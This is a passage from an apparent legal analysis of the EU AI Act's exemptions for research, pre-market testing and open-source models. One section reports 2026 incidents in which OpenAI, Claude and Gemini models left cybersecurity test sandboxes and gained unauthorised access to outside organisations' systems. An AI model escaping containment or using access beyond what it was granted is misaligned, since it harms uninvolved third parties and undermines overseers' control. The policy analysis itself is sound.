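Suppose a group wants others to be able to study how a general-purpose model's abilities develop, so it uploads a checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters saved during training) from halfway through training to a public repository. If the upload is not a commercial activity, the group has not placed anything on the market and needs no exemption. If the upload is a commercial activity, the pre-market exemption no longer covers that model, and it is doubtful that the research exemption does, for the reasons above.

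Wernick and Meding warn that such a release could bring the whole project under the Act too early. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give this warning some support, because they treat a provider's later work on the same pretrained model as part of a single lifecycle. A group that uploads an early version might therefore owe duties for later versions it has kept private. That would be a poor result for safety, since the early version is usually the least capable.

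A web demonstration is different because its user interface can make it a system, so a group that offers one to users may have put a system into service. This does not require commercial activity, but the research exemption also refers to putting systems into service.

A demonstration has a good claim to be exempt if only invited participants can use it, to rate answers for a study, but not if anyone can use it to write letters. This distinction makes sense because the developer can limit who uses the first kind and observe what happens.

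Losing the exemption matters most for general-purpose models and for systems with high-risk or banned uses.

#### Four objections

Wernick and Meding consider four objections to their position. One is that researchers should not be disadvantaged because the Act does not mention publication, since the EU's Charter protects the freedom of science. They reply that the exemptions already protect this freedom, but this is circular because the dispute is about how far those exemptions extend. Courts interpret EU legislation in line with the Charter where they can, so the objection is somewhat persuasive wherever the text is ambiguous. It would not justify every release, since the Charter also allows proportionate limits on rights.

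Another objection is that academic publishing is not commercial. This is the most damaging of the four objections because, on the narrow reading, it makes the second premise false for many releases of model weights.

A third objection is that the Act is product law and covers only finished products. This objection is weak for a finished model such as Apertus, but much stronger for a checkpoint from halfway through training, which its developers regard as incomplete and hardly anyone would choose for practical work.

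The last objection is that the Act does reach research, but that it should. Wernick and Meding agree that scientists should not release some systems, but reply that the Act is badly designed to identify those systems. They have a point about high-risk systems, because the duties there depend on an intended use, such as recruitment, that a researcher may never have considered.

Their reply is less convincing for systemic-risk models, because the Act requires developers of those models to assess and mitigate serious risks. Such checks are desirable before anyone publishes dangerous weights, and the developer can do them more cheaply than anyone else. A better exemption would cover the publication of weaker models but keep these duties for the most capable ones, whoever trained them.

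### Testing on real patients

Suppose a university hospital builds a system to find lung cancer in scans. The pre-market exemption applies while the team trains the system on archived scans. It does not cover doctors then trying the system on patients, because that is testing in real-world conditions.

The Act permits real-world tests of high-risk systems before release. Outside a regulatory sandbox, Article 60 requires a testing plan, an authority's approval and, normally, the participants' informed consent. Tests can last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

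The 2026 amendments made real-world testing under Article 60 more useful to hospitals. The article originally covered only the uses in Annex III, but diagnostic systems usually fall under Annex I because they are medical devices. The amendments extended it to Annex I products, subject to safeguards and to any other law on testing them. For products that mostly follow their own sectoral rules, such as aircraft and cars, member states may decide whether to allow such tests, and must adopt a framework if they do.

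Hospitals often run a new system silently before doctors rely on it. The system makes predictions from live scans, but no one treating the patient sees the predictions. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still be real-world testing, because the team is testing the system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. If the team checks only whether scans reach the server intact, the work may remain in the development phase.

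A strict reading of the exemption would regulate silent trials too heavily. In a silent trial, no doctor sees the predictions, so they cannot lead to a wrong treatment. Careless collection of patient data can harm privacy, but data protection law already covers that. If silent trials need the same approval as live ones, a cautious hospital could skip the silent stage and go straight to the riskier live one. Meszaros and colleagues also see the opposite danger, that developers could stream ward data to their laboratory to test a nearly finished product while calling it research.

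Only Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from its exemption, so a team might argue that a real-world study aimed purely at knowledge remains exempt under Article 2(6). That argument could work for a silent study with no plans for later clinical use. It would probably fail once doctors relied on the output, because treating a patient is a purpose other than research. Even where the AI Act does not apply, the hospital would need whatever ethical review and approval medical law requires.

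### Research on banned systems

The Act bans both the supply and the use of certain systems. For example, it bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Researchers have good reasons to study these systems, such as to measure how often they are wrong.

If a university builds an emotion detector solely to study it, Article 2(6) appears to exempt it from the whole Act, including the bans. But Wernick and Meding expect a narrow interpretation, because legislators put protection from banned practices ahead of innovation. They see more legal risk for researchers who study a banned system that somebody else built. Its maker did not develop it solely for research, so the exemption does not apply, and the university could be liable as a deployer.

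This places the stricter rule on the less risky work. An audit of an existing product creates no new system and may reveal harm that is already happening, while a new detector is one more system that someone could steal or misuse. The problem is smaller in practice because some bans apply only in certain settings. Testing an emotion detector on paid volunteers in an independent laboratory is arguably not use in a workplace or an educational institution. A university that tests it on its own students would find this harder to argue.

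Legislators dealt with research more directly in the ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. The preamble to the amending act says the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail, to check whether the system complies. This depends on whether national law gives the testers a defence, so a university can't rely on the AI Act alone.

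The same preamble has no equivalent passage for non-consensual intimate images, although a tester might have to try to produce one to check whether the safeguards work. Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by using photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, since the ban does not cover images made with the depicted person's valid consent.

### Proposed remedies and missing guidance

Wernick and Meding suggest ways researchers could reduce their exposure under the current text. Researchers could release a bare model without an interface and state that its intended purpose is scientific research, perhaps with the label "pre-compliant research publications". They could also use a licence that restricts other uses.

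A statement of purpose would help most with high-risk systems, because a system's intended use largely determines whether it is high-risk. Anyone else who later turned a research system into a recruitment tool would become responsible for the new use. Wernick and Meding concede that such a statement may not help with general-purpose models, which have many uses, and would not cover obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

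A model released under a research-only licence does not count as open source under the Act, so an academic may have to choose between a stronger claim to the research exemption and a claim to the open-source exemption. The licence also does not stop anyone who is willing to break it. Checking who wants to download a model would help support the claim that its "sole purpose" is research and would reduce misuse, but it would make the model less open.

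For these reasons, Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. They say either should explain how models differ from systems, when academic publishing triggers duties, whether disclaimers and research-only licences are valid, and how the exemptions apply to banned systems, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Meszaros and colleagues ask for clearer definitions of scientific research and real-world conditions, and for transparency from research projects with company partners.

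In its late 2025 proposal for the amendments, the European Commission recognised the need for guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Its *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice published on 30 January, reported that stakeholders wanted more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. The notice announced that guidance on a range of practical questions would follow during 2026.

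The Commission does not appear to have issued dedicated guidance on the research exemptions by early December. In May, however, it opened a consultation on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry.

The amendments made real-world testing easier but appear to have left the wording of both exemptions unchanged. The amending act's explanations of its changes to definitions, bans and testing do not cover academic publication or the meaning of "sole purpose". If the Commission's guidance concentrates on medicine, as the requests did, it may settle the status of silent hospital trials but leave a computer scientist unsure about uploading a language model. Even guidance that covered both would not bind the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled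 on either exemption.

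## Companies' use of research exemptions

Companies can also benefit from the exemptions that leave academics unsure whether they may publish a model. A company may test a powerful model before release without being subject to the AI Act's safety duties, or it may build a product on research done by a university or nonprofit. Accidents in 2026 led to a dispute between the European Commission and lawyers over pre-release testing. Companies' use of research partners is well documented in copyright, but not yet under the AI Act.

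### Tests that reached outside systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and that the earliest incidents occurred in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. By publication, Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

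Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also describes a May incident in which OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required for the RubyGems incident. The Commission is therefore assuming that the reporting duty can apply to a test.

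These tests were safety work. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it puts on released models to measure what the models could do. There is a good reason to exempt such testing, since a company that risked a penalty with every test might test less. But the accidents harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part, and the developers and their testing contractors were in the best position to prevent them. Anthropic acknowledges that more careful checks of the test environment and live monitoring could have stopped the incidents or made them less likely. Under Calabresi's standard, the people who run a test should have the duty to secure it.

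### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

The lawyers' argument relies on the pre-market exemption, which keeps testing outside the Act until someone places the model on the market or puts the system into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, made this argument in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to the summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Scannell said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also called it a stretch to say that a company puts an AI agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's definitions support this last point, because putting into service means supplying a system for use, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

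The Commission's two statements of its position do not quite match. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pretraining run. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A badly secured test could therefore breach the Act under the lifecycle view even if nothing went wrong, whereas under the official's view the Act becomes enforceable only once there are effects outside the laboratory.

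The lifecycle view has some support in the text. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks that may stem from the "development", release or use of those models. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the compute threshold, and a provider can learn this long before release. Lawyers can reply that the pre-market exemption applies to the whole Act and that "development" in Article 55 could mean later work on a model already on sale, but the notification duty would be harder for them to explain.

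The text of the law gives less support to the official's view. The pre-market exemption has no exception for accidents. It does exclude testing in real-world conditions, but that means trying a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the Hugging Face incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason for the law to cover such escapes, but it does not show that the law already does.

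Whether the exemption applies could depend on which model a company was testing. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Euronews, the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. If so, the exemption could apply to all of them. It does not cover further tests of a model the company has already released.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. Gori traces the difficulty to the Act's origins in product law, which centres on the moment a product enters the market. Unlike most unfinished products, an AI model can do damage before then.

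### Models that companies use only internally

A company may also keep a model to itself permanently and use it for its own work, including research on better AI. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would cover this:

- The company puts a system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the EU.
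- The company places a system on the market when it makes the system available for use in its own business.
- The company is a deployer if it is in the EU, or has staff there who use the system.
- The company runs the system abroad, but people in the EU, such as its staff, use the output.

The first reading is the strongest, because the definition of "putting into service" expressly includes a developer's own use. The second stretches the meaning of "market", since the company supplies the system only to itself. The other two may be correct but would have less effect, because the Act's main duties for advanced models fall on their providers.

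The main objection is that Article 2(1) mentions "putting into service" only for systems, so a company could argue that running a general-purpose model internally does not trigger the duties for models. Apollo Research replies that a company normally has to build a model into a system before its staff can use it, and that Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but it also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. The reply is therefore strongest for the most capable models, where the duties matter most, but it relies on a recital, which is not binding.

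A company might instead claim the research exemption by arguing that its internal model is used only for research. Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow. A model that helps engineers build the next commercial model would fail the condition that research be its "sole purpose". However, Apollo Research accepts that the Commission could read the exemption broadly enough to cover AI research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. A large project can still be science, but physicists at CERN, unlike a company building commercial models, are not developing a product to sell.

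On this reading, the pre-market exemption ends when a company starts to use a model, even if only its own staff have access. The 2026 tests would then be exempt if the companies had not yet deployed the models. But this reading is inconsistent with the broader claim that the Act never covers an unreleased model. The boundary between testing and use would be hard to police, since staff could "try out" a model in their daily work for months. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by expressly requiring large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

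The same reading would treat a public laboratory that used its model only for science more leniently than a company, even though either one's model could escape from a test. By contrast, extending the systemic-risk duties to the whole development process would burden few noncommercial developers, since even Apertus stayed below the EU's compute threshold.

### Information requests and possible formal cases

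Officials told the Reuters journalist Foo that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their hacking incidents before the incidents became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August the Commission had sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It also names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models had been involved in hacking incidents.

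The AI Office later sent requests specifically about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control of models, according to the European Commission's page about the panel.

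In early December the Commission had not opened a formal case, but Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it might open one that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would follow the lifecycle view and test whether the duty to assess risks applies before release.

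OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, which may give the Commission a narrower option. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping the code's commitments, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. But the code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act's scope, so a company could still argue that the Act did not apply to the test.

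The AI Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers suit a product on sale, but would do little about a model that only its developer can use. Requiring changes to the tests would be a better remedy for such a model. Pandit suggested that regulators could limit a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems.

### Stable Diffusion and "data laundering"

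Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, shows how a company can benefit from others' research. It grew out of work by Björn Ommer's research group at LMU Munich, a public university, and a researcher at the company Runway. Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing for the released version. The training images came from LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images. LAION, a German nonprofit association, compiled the list with some funding from Stability AI. Stability AI then offered Stable Diffusion through its paid service, DreamStudio, and in October 2022 it announced that it had raised $101 million.

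The technology writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering" in a September 2022 essay, *AI Data Laundering*. He argued that when academics and nonprofits collect the data and train the model, a company can profit from the model while avoiding much of the accountability. Copyright holders may also have a weaker case because the copying took place in a noncommercial setting. One of his other examples was a Meta video generator trained partly on about ten million stock-footage clips that Oxford researchers had collected from Shutterstock.

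One answer to Baio is that the research was real and came months before the release. Rombach and colleagues, the Munich researchers and their co-author at Runway, published the method in December 2021. Runway said in October 2022 that Stability AI had donated computing power to retrain an existing model, so the company looks more like a late sponsor than a client that commissioned the work. LAION also made its dataset free to everyone and advised against using it to build finished commercial products.

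These answers weaken the suggestion that Stability AI set up the arrangement to avoid the law, but Baio's concern about accountability still applies, whatever the partners intended. The funding, the computing and the commercial product are well documented. Some of the Munich researchers later worked for Stability AI, so the university and the company were not strictly separate.

The arrangement also created a safety problem. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION could have prevented the problem with the least effort, since it could have filtered the links once for everyone. Yet publishing such a dataset today would not make LAION a provider under the AI Act, because a dataset is neither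 a model nor a system.

### The Hamburg rulings

German courts have considered whether LAION's work counted as research. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building the dataset. German copyright law lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if the purpose is noncommercial scientific research.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It accepted that compiling a dataset can be scientific research, even if the compiling itself produces no new knowledge, because researchers can later use the dataset to gain knowledge. The court found LAION's purpose noncommercial because LAION published the dataset free of charge, and it considered companies' use of the dataset irrelevant.

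Kneschke argued that LAION's links with Stability AI ruled out the research privilege. German law withholds the privilege from an organisation if a private company has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The lower court held that Kneschke had not shown preferential access. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. It also accepted the research privilege, and it relied on a general data-mining exception that companies can use unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The courts ruled on copying an image to build a dataset, not on whether a company may train a commercial model on that dataset.

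The German test would be easier to apply to AI models than the AI Act's "sole purpose" test, because a court can examine contracts, funding and who received the results first. It would catch a company that controlled a laboratory and kept the best results for itself, but it would allow a company to pay for research and use the results once they were public. This may be reasonable in copyright, where open publication benefits everyone, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model also makes it available to criminals.

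Partnering with a nonprofit or university would help a company less under the AI Act than under copyright law. Under copyright law, the nonprofit may lawfully make the copies, and the company may never need to make its own. Under the AI Act, a company that markets a university's model under its own name becomes the provider and cannot rely on the university's research purpose. The company might still benefit, because the university may have developed the model without the records or risk assessments that the Act would otherwise have required.

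The more serious gap would arise if the university published the model itself and the company built a product on it. On the narrow reading of "commercial activity", the university might not be a provider. The company would be the provider of its own system, but the model might have no provider. In that case, nobody would have had a duty to test the model before release, although the university could have tested it more easily than the company could afterwards.

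### Avoidance that remains hypothetical

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes more broadly how companies might avoid the AI Act. It uses the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. A company might try to stay outside the Act's scope, fit its work into an exemption, or get that work classified in a category with lighter duties. The incentive is partly financial. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models.

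Yew and colleagues describe several ways a company could misuse the research exemption. It could keep its findings secret, use research jobs and patents to keep talent and ideas from competitors, or let the results of exempt research gradually enter its products. The last matters most for safety because it would expose people to models or data that had not gone through the Act's checks. Secrecy and hoarding talent mainly harm science and competition.

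Colonna argued in 2023 that the research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act invites regulatory arbitrage because it does not clearly exclude commercial research. This is partly right. Article 2(6) does not require a developer to be a nonprofit, so a company laboratory that studies how models work could qualify. But the exemption covers only systems and models developed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, which should exclude most of what a company does to improve its products.

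Colonna also thought it unfair for an organisation to claim the exemption without making its results public. Such a condition would need careful wording, because academics may lose the exemption if they publish a model. Legislators could require researchers to publish their findings but not their model weights. This would give other scientists something in return for the exemption and keep dangerous models contained.

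Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoidance of the AI Act so far, and they take many of their examples from other fields. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. In the United States, several defendants in patent cases claimed an exemption for experiments while pursuing revenue, and the courts rejected their claims. These cases show that research exemptions attract commercial users, but they are weak evidence of how AI companies will behave.

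There appears to be no known case of a company moving model development to a university to avoid the AI Act. The closest documented practice in AI is the commercial use of datasets that academics released only for research. Companies also have limited incentive to move development, because the pre-market exemption already lets them train and test a model in their own laboratories without giving a partner any control over the work.

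## The EU exemption for open-source models

A university or charity that cannot rely on the research exemptions may still reduce its duties under the AI Act by choosing an open-source licence. The Act has one exemption for open-source systems and another for open-source general-purpose models. Neither depends on who the developer is, so companies can use them too. The exemption for models removes documentation duties but not safety-testing duties, because the Act requires such testing only for systemic-risk models, which do not qualify for the exemption.

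### Two exemptions

Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the whole Act, with some large exceptions. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source general-purpose models from three duties. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendments did not change Article 2(12), and the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the current duties for models.

| | Open-source systems | Open-source general-purpose models |
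|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 2(12) | Articles 53(2) and 54(6) |
| Duties removed | All duties under the Act | Technical documentation for authorities; documentation for those who build systems on the model; an authorised representative in the EU, for providers outside it |
| Duties that remain | None | Copyright policy; public summary of training data; cooperation with authorities |
| When the exemption ends | The system is high-risk, banned under Article 5 or subject to transparency duties under Article 50 | The model is a systemic-risk model |

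The exclusion in Article 2(12) covers open-source systems, while the copyright policy and training-data summary are duties of model providers. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, confuses the two when it calls the exclusion "largely formal" because those duties remain.

inno3 is nearly right about the result, though for a different reason. The exemption for systems ends when someone places a system on the market, or puts it into service, as high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties, and those are nearly all the systems that the Act regulates. For the rest, the main duty left to remove is supporting AI literacy among staff. A charity's open-source chatbot for the public gets no relief, because Article 50 applies to it.

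An open-source system could also become high-risk without its provider intending it. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Open-source licences normally permit every use, so a university that published a general tool for sorting documents might be treated as having supplied a high-risk recruitment system. It can avoid this without changing the licence by stating in the instructions that the tool is not for recruitment.

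Image generators lose the exemption because Article 50 covers synthetic content, and they may also come under the new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent. The preamble to the European Union's amending act calls for safeguards that withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". This standard is hard to meet for an open-source developer whose only safeguard is a filter, because a user may be able to delete the filter from the code in a minute. The preamble also suggests removing sexual images from the training data, which would be harder to undo.

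The exemption for models has more practical effect. Without it, a provider would have to describe its training, testing and evaluation results for the AI Office, and write separate documentation for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU, such as Ai2 or the makers of Apertus, would also have to appoint a representative there.

Legislators still require open-source developers to have a copyright policy and a training-data summary because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data went into a model. The policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

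The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers must meet all the usual duties as well as the extra ones for that class. One extra duty is to protect the model from theft, which makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. The duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks make more sense for an open release than for a closed one, because the developer must get them right before release.

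Developers of very small models usually don't need the exemption, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The smallest of Ai2's Olmicro models, with 275 million parameters, would have to train on about 60 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists a separate exemption for components. Under Article 25(4), suppliers of components for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give its provider the information it needs. People who publish components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A student who publishes an open-source birdsong recogniser therefore has no such duty to a company that builds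 it into a regulated product.

### The Commission's conditions

The Act does not define "free and open-source licence". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025 and reproduced by PPC Land (2025), explain how the Commission applies the term to models. This appears to be the latest version. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but according to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

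The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms. It cannot limit use to research or noncommercial purposes, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence for certain commercial uses or for services with many users.

The developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information includes the model's capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a system. The developer does not have to publish the training data, the training code or the results of its own tests.

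The exemption also does not apply if the developer monetises the model, which the guidelines define more broadly than charging a price. Monetisation includes offering the model free to academics but charging companies, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own website with an access fee or paid advertisements. Developers may sell optional services if people can use the model freely without them. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, do not count as monetisation.

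Collecting personal data as a condition of access counts too, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial or financial gain. Suppose a university asks everyone who downloads its model for a name and institution, to report the figures to its funder. Under the guidelines' wording, the university could lose the exemption even though it earns nothing from the data, because its purpose is not security. Counting downloads without collecting personal data would avoid the problem.

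### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose, and study, modify and share it. The developer must also release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share.

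The Initiative's definition requires developers to disclose much more than the Commission does. inno3 calls the Act's version minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor any practical way to reproduce the model. A company that publishes its weights under a standard licence but keeps its training code secret can meet the Commission's conditions but not the Initiative's. The Act requires a summary of the training data, which narrows the difference but is not enough to rebuild the model.

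The Commission is stricter than the Initiative about monetisation. The Initiative has no rule against it, so a developer could publish everything, charge for the download and still meet its definition. The two differ because the Initiative is concerned with what people can do with a system once they have it, while the Commission is deciding whom to excuse from legal duties.

### How the conditions apply

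Ai2's Olmo 3 meets both definitions. Its licence, Apache 2.0, allows any use, and Ai2 publishes the weights, code and data free of charge. Google pays Ai2 for other work, not for access to Olmo. If Ai2 is a provider, the exemption means it does not have to appoint a representative or write two sets of documentation, much of which would repeat what it has already published.

Ai2 would still have to summarise its training data on the AI Office's template. The reason for this duty hardly applies to Olmo, since anyone can examine the data directly, but filling in the template takes little work compared with training a model. The copyright policy is more demanding, though a public project can manage it. Apertus's developers checked which websites had opted out of AI crawling and removed those sites' pages even from older collections.

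Llama, the family of open-weight models that Meta began releasing in 2023, does not qualify for the exemption. Since Llama 2, its licence has required any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for separate permission. Only a few companies are that large, but under the guidelines a threshold of this kind means Meta loses the exemption entirely.

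One version of Llama 3.1 is the same size as the larger Apertus model and used about the same training compute. Apertus, also released under Apache 2.0, can claim the exemption. Llama cannot, even though the user threshold in Meta's licence protects Meta from rivals and does not affect what the model can do. The largest Llama 3.1 model would not qualify under any licence, because training its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold.

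Suppose a university trains a 7-billion-parameter language model on 3 trillion tokens and, out of caution, releases it under a research-only licence. The training takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, just enough for the Commission to presume that the model is general-purpose. If the university counts as a provider, its licence disqualifies it from the open-source exemption, and it must write documentation for companies that build on the model, even though the licence forbids most of them to do so. The university could avoid this duty by allowing commercial use, but that would expose more people to the model.

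The Commission's position is coherent if the exemption is meant to reward sharing, since a research-only model benefits fewer people. It is harder to defend as a response to risk. A university that wants some control could use an open licence and verify who downloads the model, which the guidelines allow if the verification does not discriminate unfairly. But the licence must let everyone who downloads the model pass it on, so any of them could lawfully upload a copy for public use.

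A charity can charge users for hosting its model and keep the exemption if it also publishes the weights for free download, because the hosting is then an optional service. This would apply, for example, to a charity that spends €40,000 a year on servers and recovers exactly that amount from users. If people could reach the model only through its paid website, the charity would lose the exemption, because it would have monetised the model even without making a profit, and because the weights would not be public.

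This result is easier to justify for transparency than for preventing misuse. Outsiders cannot inspect a hosted model's weights, so they need its documentation more. But misuse is easier to control when the model stays on the developer's servers.

The guidelines may also be more generous here than the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page treats a component as monetised if the developer earns money through "technical support or other services" related to it, and makes no exception for optional services. A court that read this literally could hold that even optional hosting ends the exemption. Hosting fees would also make it harder for the charity to argue that its release is not a commercial activity and therefore falls outside the Act.

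Some developers want an open licence that forbids a few dangerous uses. One passage of the guidelines allows no restrictions on use except those about attribution and sharing on the same terms. A later passage, however, allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission added this allowance after consulting on a draft, which may explain why the two passages are hard to reconcile.

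The later passage is more specific, so a ban on designing biological weapons would probably be acceptable. BigScience's licence for BLOOM is a harder case. It forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime, a use that clearly threatens fundamental rights, but it also forbids using it for medical advice. Medical advice could include harmless general questions about health, so an authority might find that ban disproportionate. A developer could lose the whole exemption over one doubtful clause. The Open Source Initiative would reject all of these terms, because it requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

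Losing such clauses would do limited damage to safety, since criminals ignore licences. The clauses may still influence companies and public bodies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A cautious developer could put the same warnings in the instructions, where they would not affect the licence.

### Openness as a sign of low risk or noncommercial purpose

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license* justifies the exemption on the grounds that shared models help research and innovation, and that published weights and basic information ensure a high level of transparency. The exemption therefore treats openness as a substitute for documentation. Legislators did not claim that open models are safe, and they accepted that an open model can be dangerous by denying the exemption to systemic-risk models.

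Releasing a model's weights is only a partial substitute for documenting it. People who have the weights can test how the model behaves, but they cannot tell what dangerous material its developer filtered out of the training data, or what the developer found in its own tests. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) compared more than 40 generative systems and found that many supposedly open models were at best open-weight. They ranked Ai2's OLMo and BigScience's BLOOMZ among the most open, and Meta's Llama models among the least. They also warned that the Act's exemption gives companies a reason to call their models open while withholding information about the data.

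The exemption also makes it harder to check who qualifies for it. Providers normally have to document a model's training compute, which is the main test of whether the model poses systemic risk. A provider that claims the exemption does not have to keep that documentation. The AI Office can still ask for the figure, and providers must still report models above the compute threshold, but the Office may not know which developers to ask.

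Openness is a poor guide to risk. A model with published weights is easier to misuse than an identical model that runs only on its developer's servers, because users can remove the published model's safeguards in private. Open models have often been less capable than the best closed ones, so they may have posed less risk on average. But that lower risk would come from their lower capability, which regulators can measure directly, if roughly, through compute and testing.

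The monetisation rule makes openness a slightly better sign of noncommercial purpose, since it excludes developers who sell access to the model itself. But companies can profit from a free model in other ways. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows any use, and sold access to it on its own servers. Those sales look like an optional service because anyone can run the model elsewhere. Pretraining the underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so DeepSeek can probably claim the exemption on the same terms as a university.

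The exemption is also relevant to the dispute about what counts as a "commercial activity". If a free release without monetisation were never commercial, its developer would never be a provider, and Article 53(2) would exempt nobody. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission also accepts that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market". Both points weaken the claim that all free releases are outside the Act. Universities' releases might still be outside it, because the exemption would have a purpose even if it covered only companies like DeepSeek that give models away for business reasons.

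### Arguments for and against the relief

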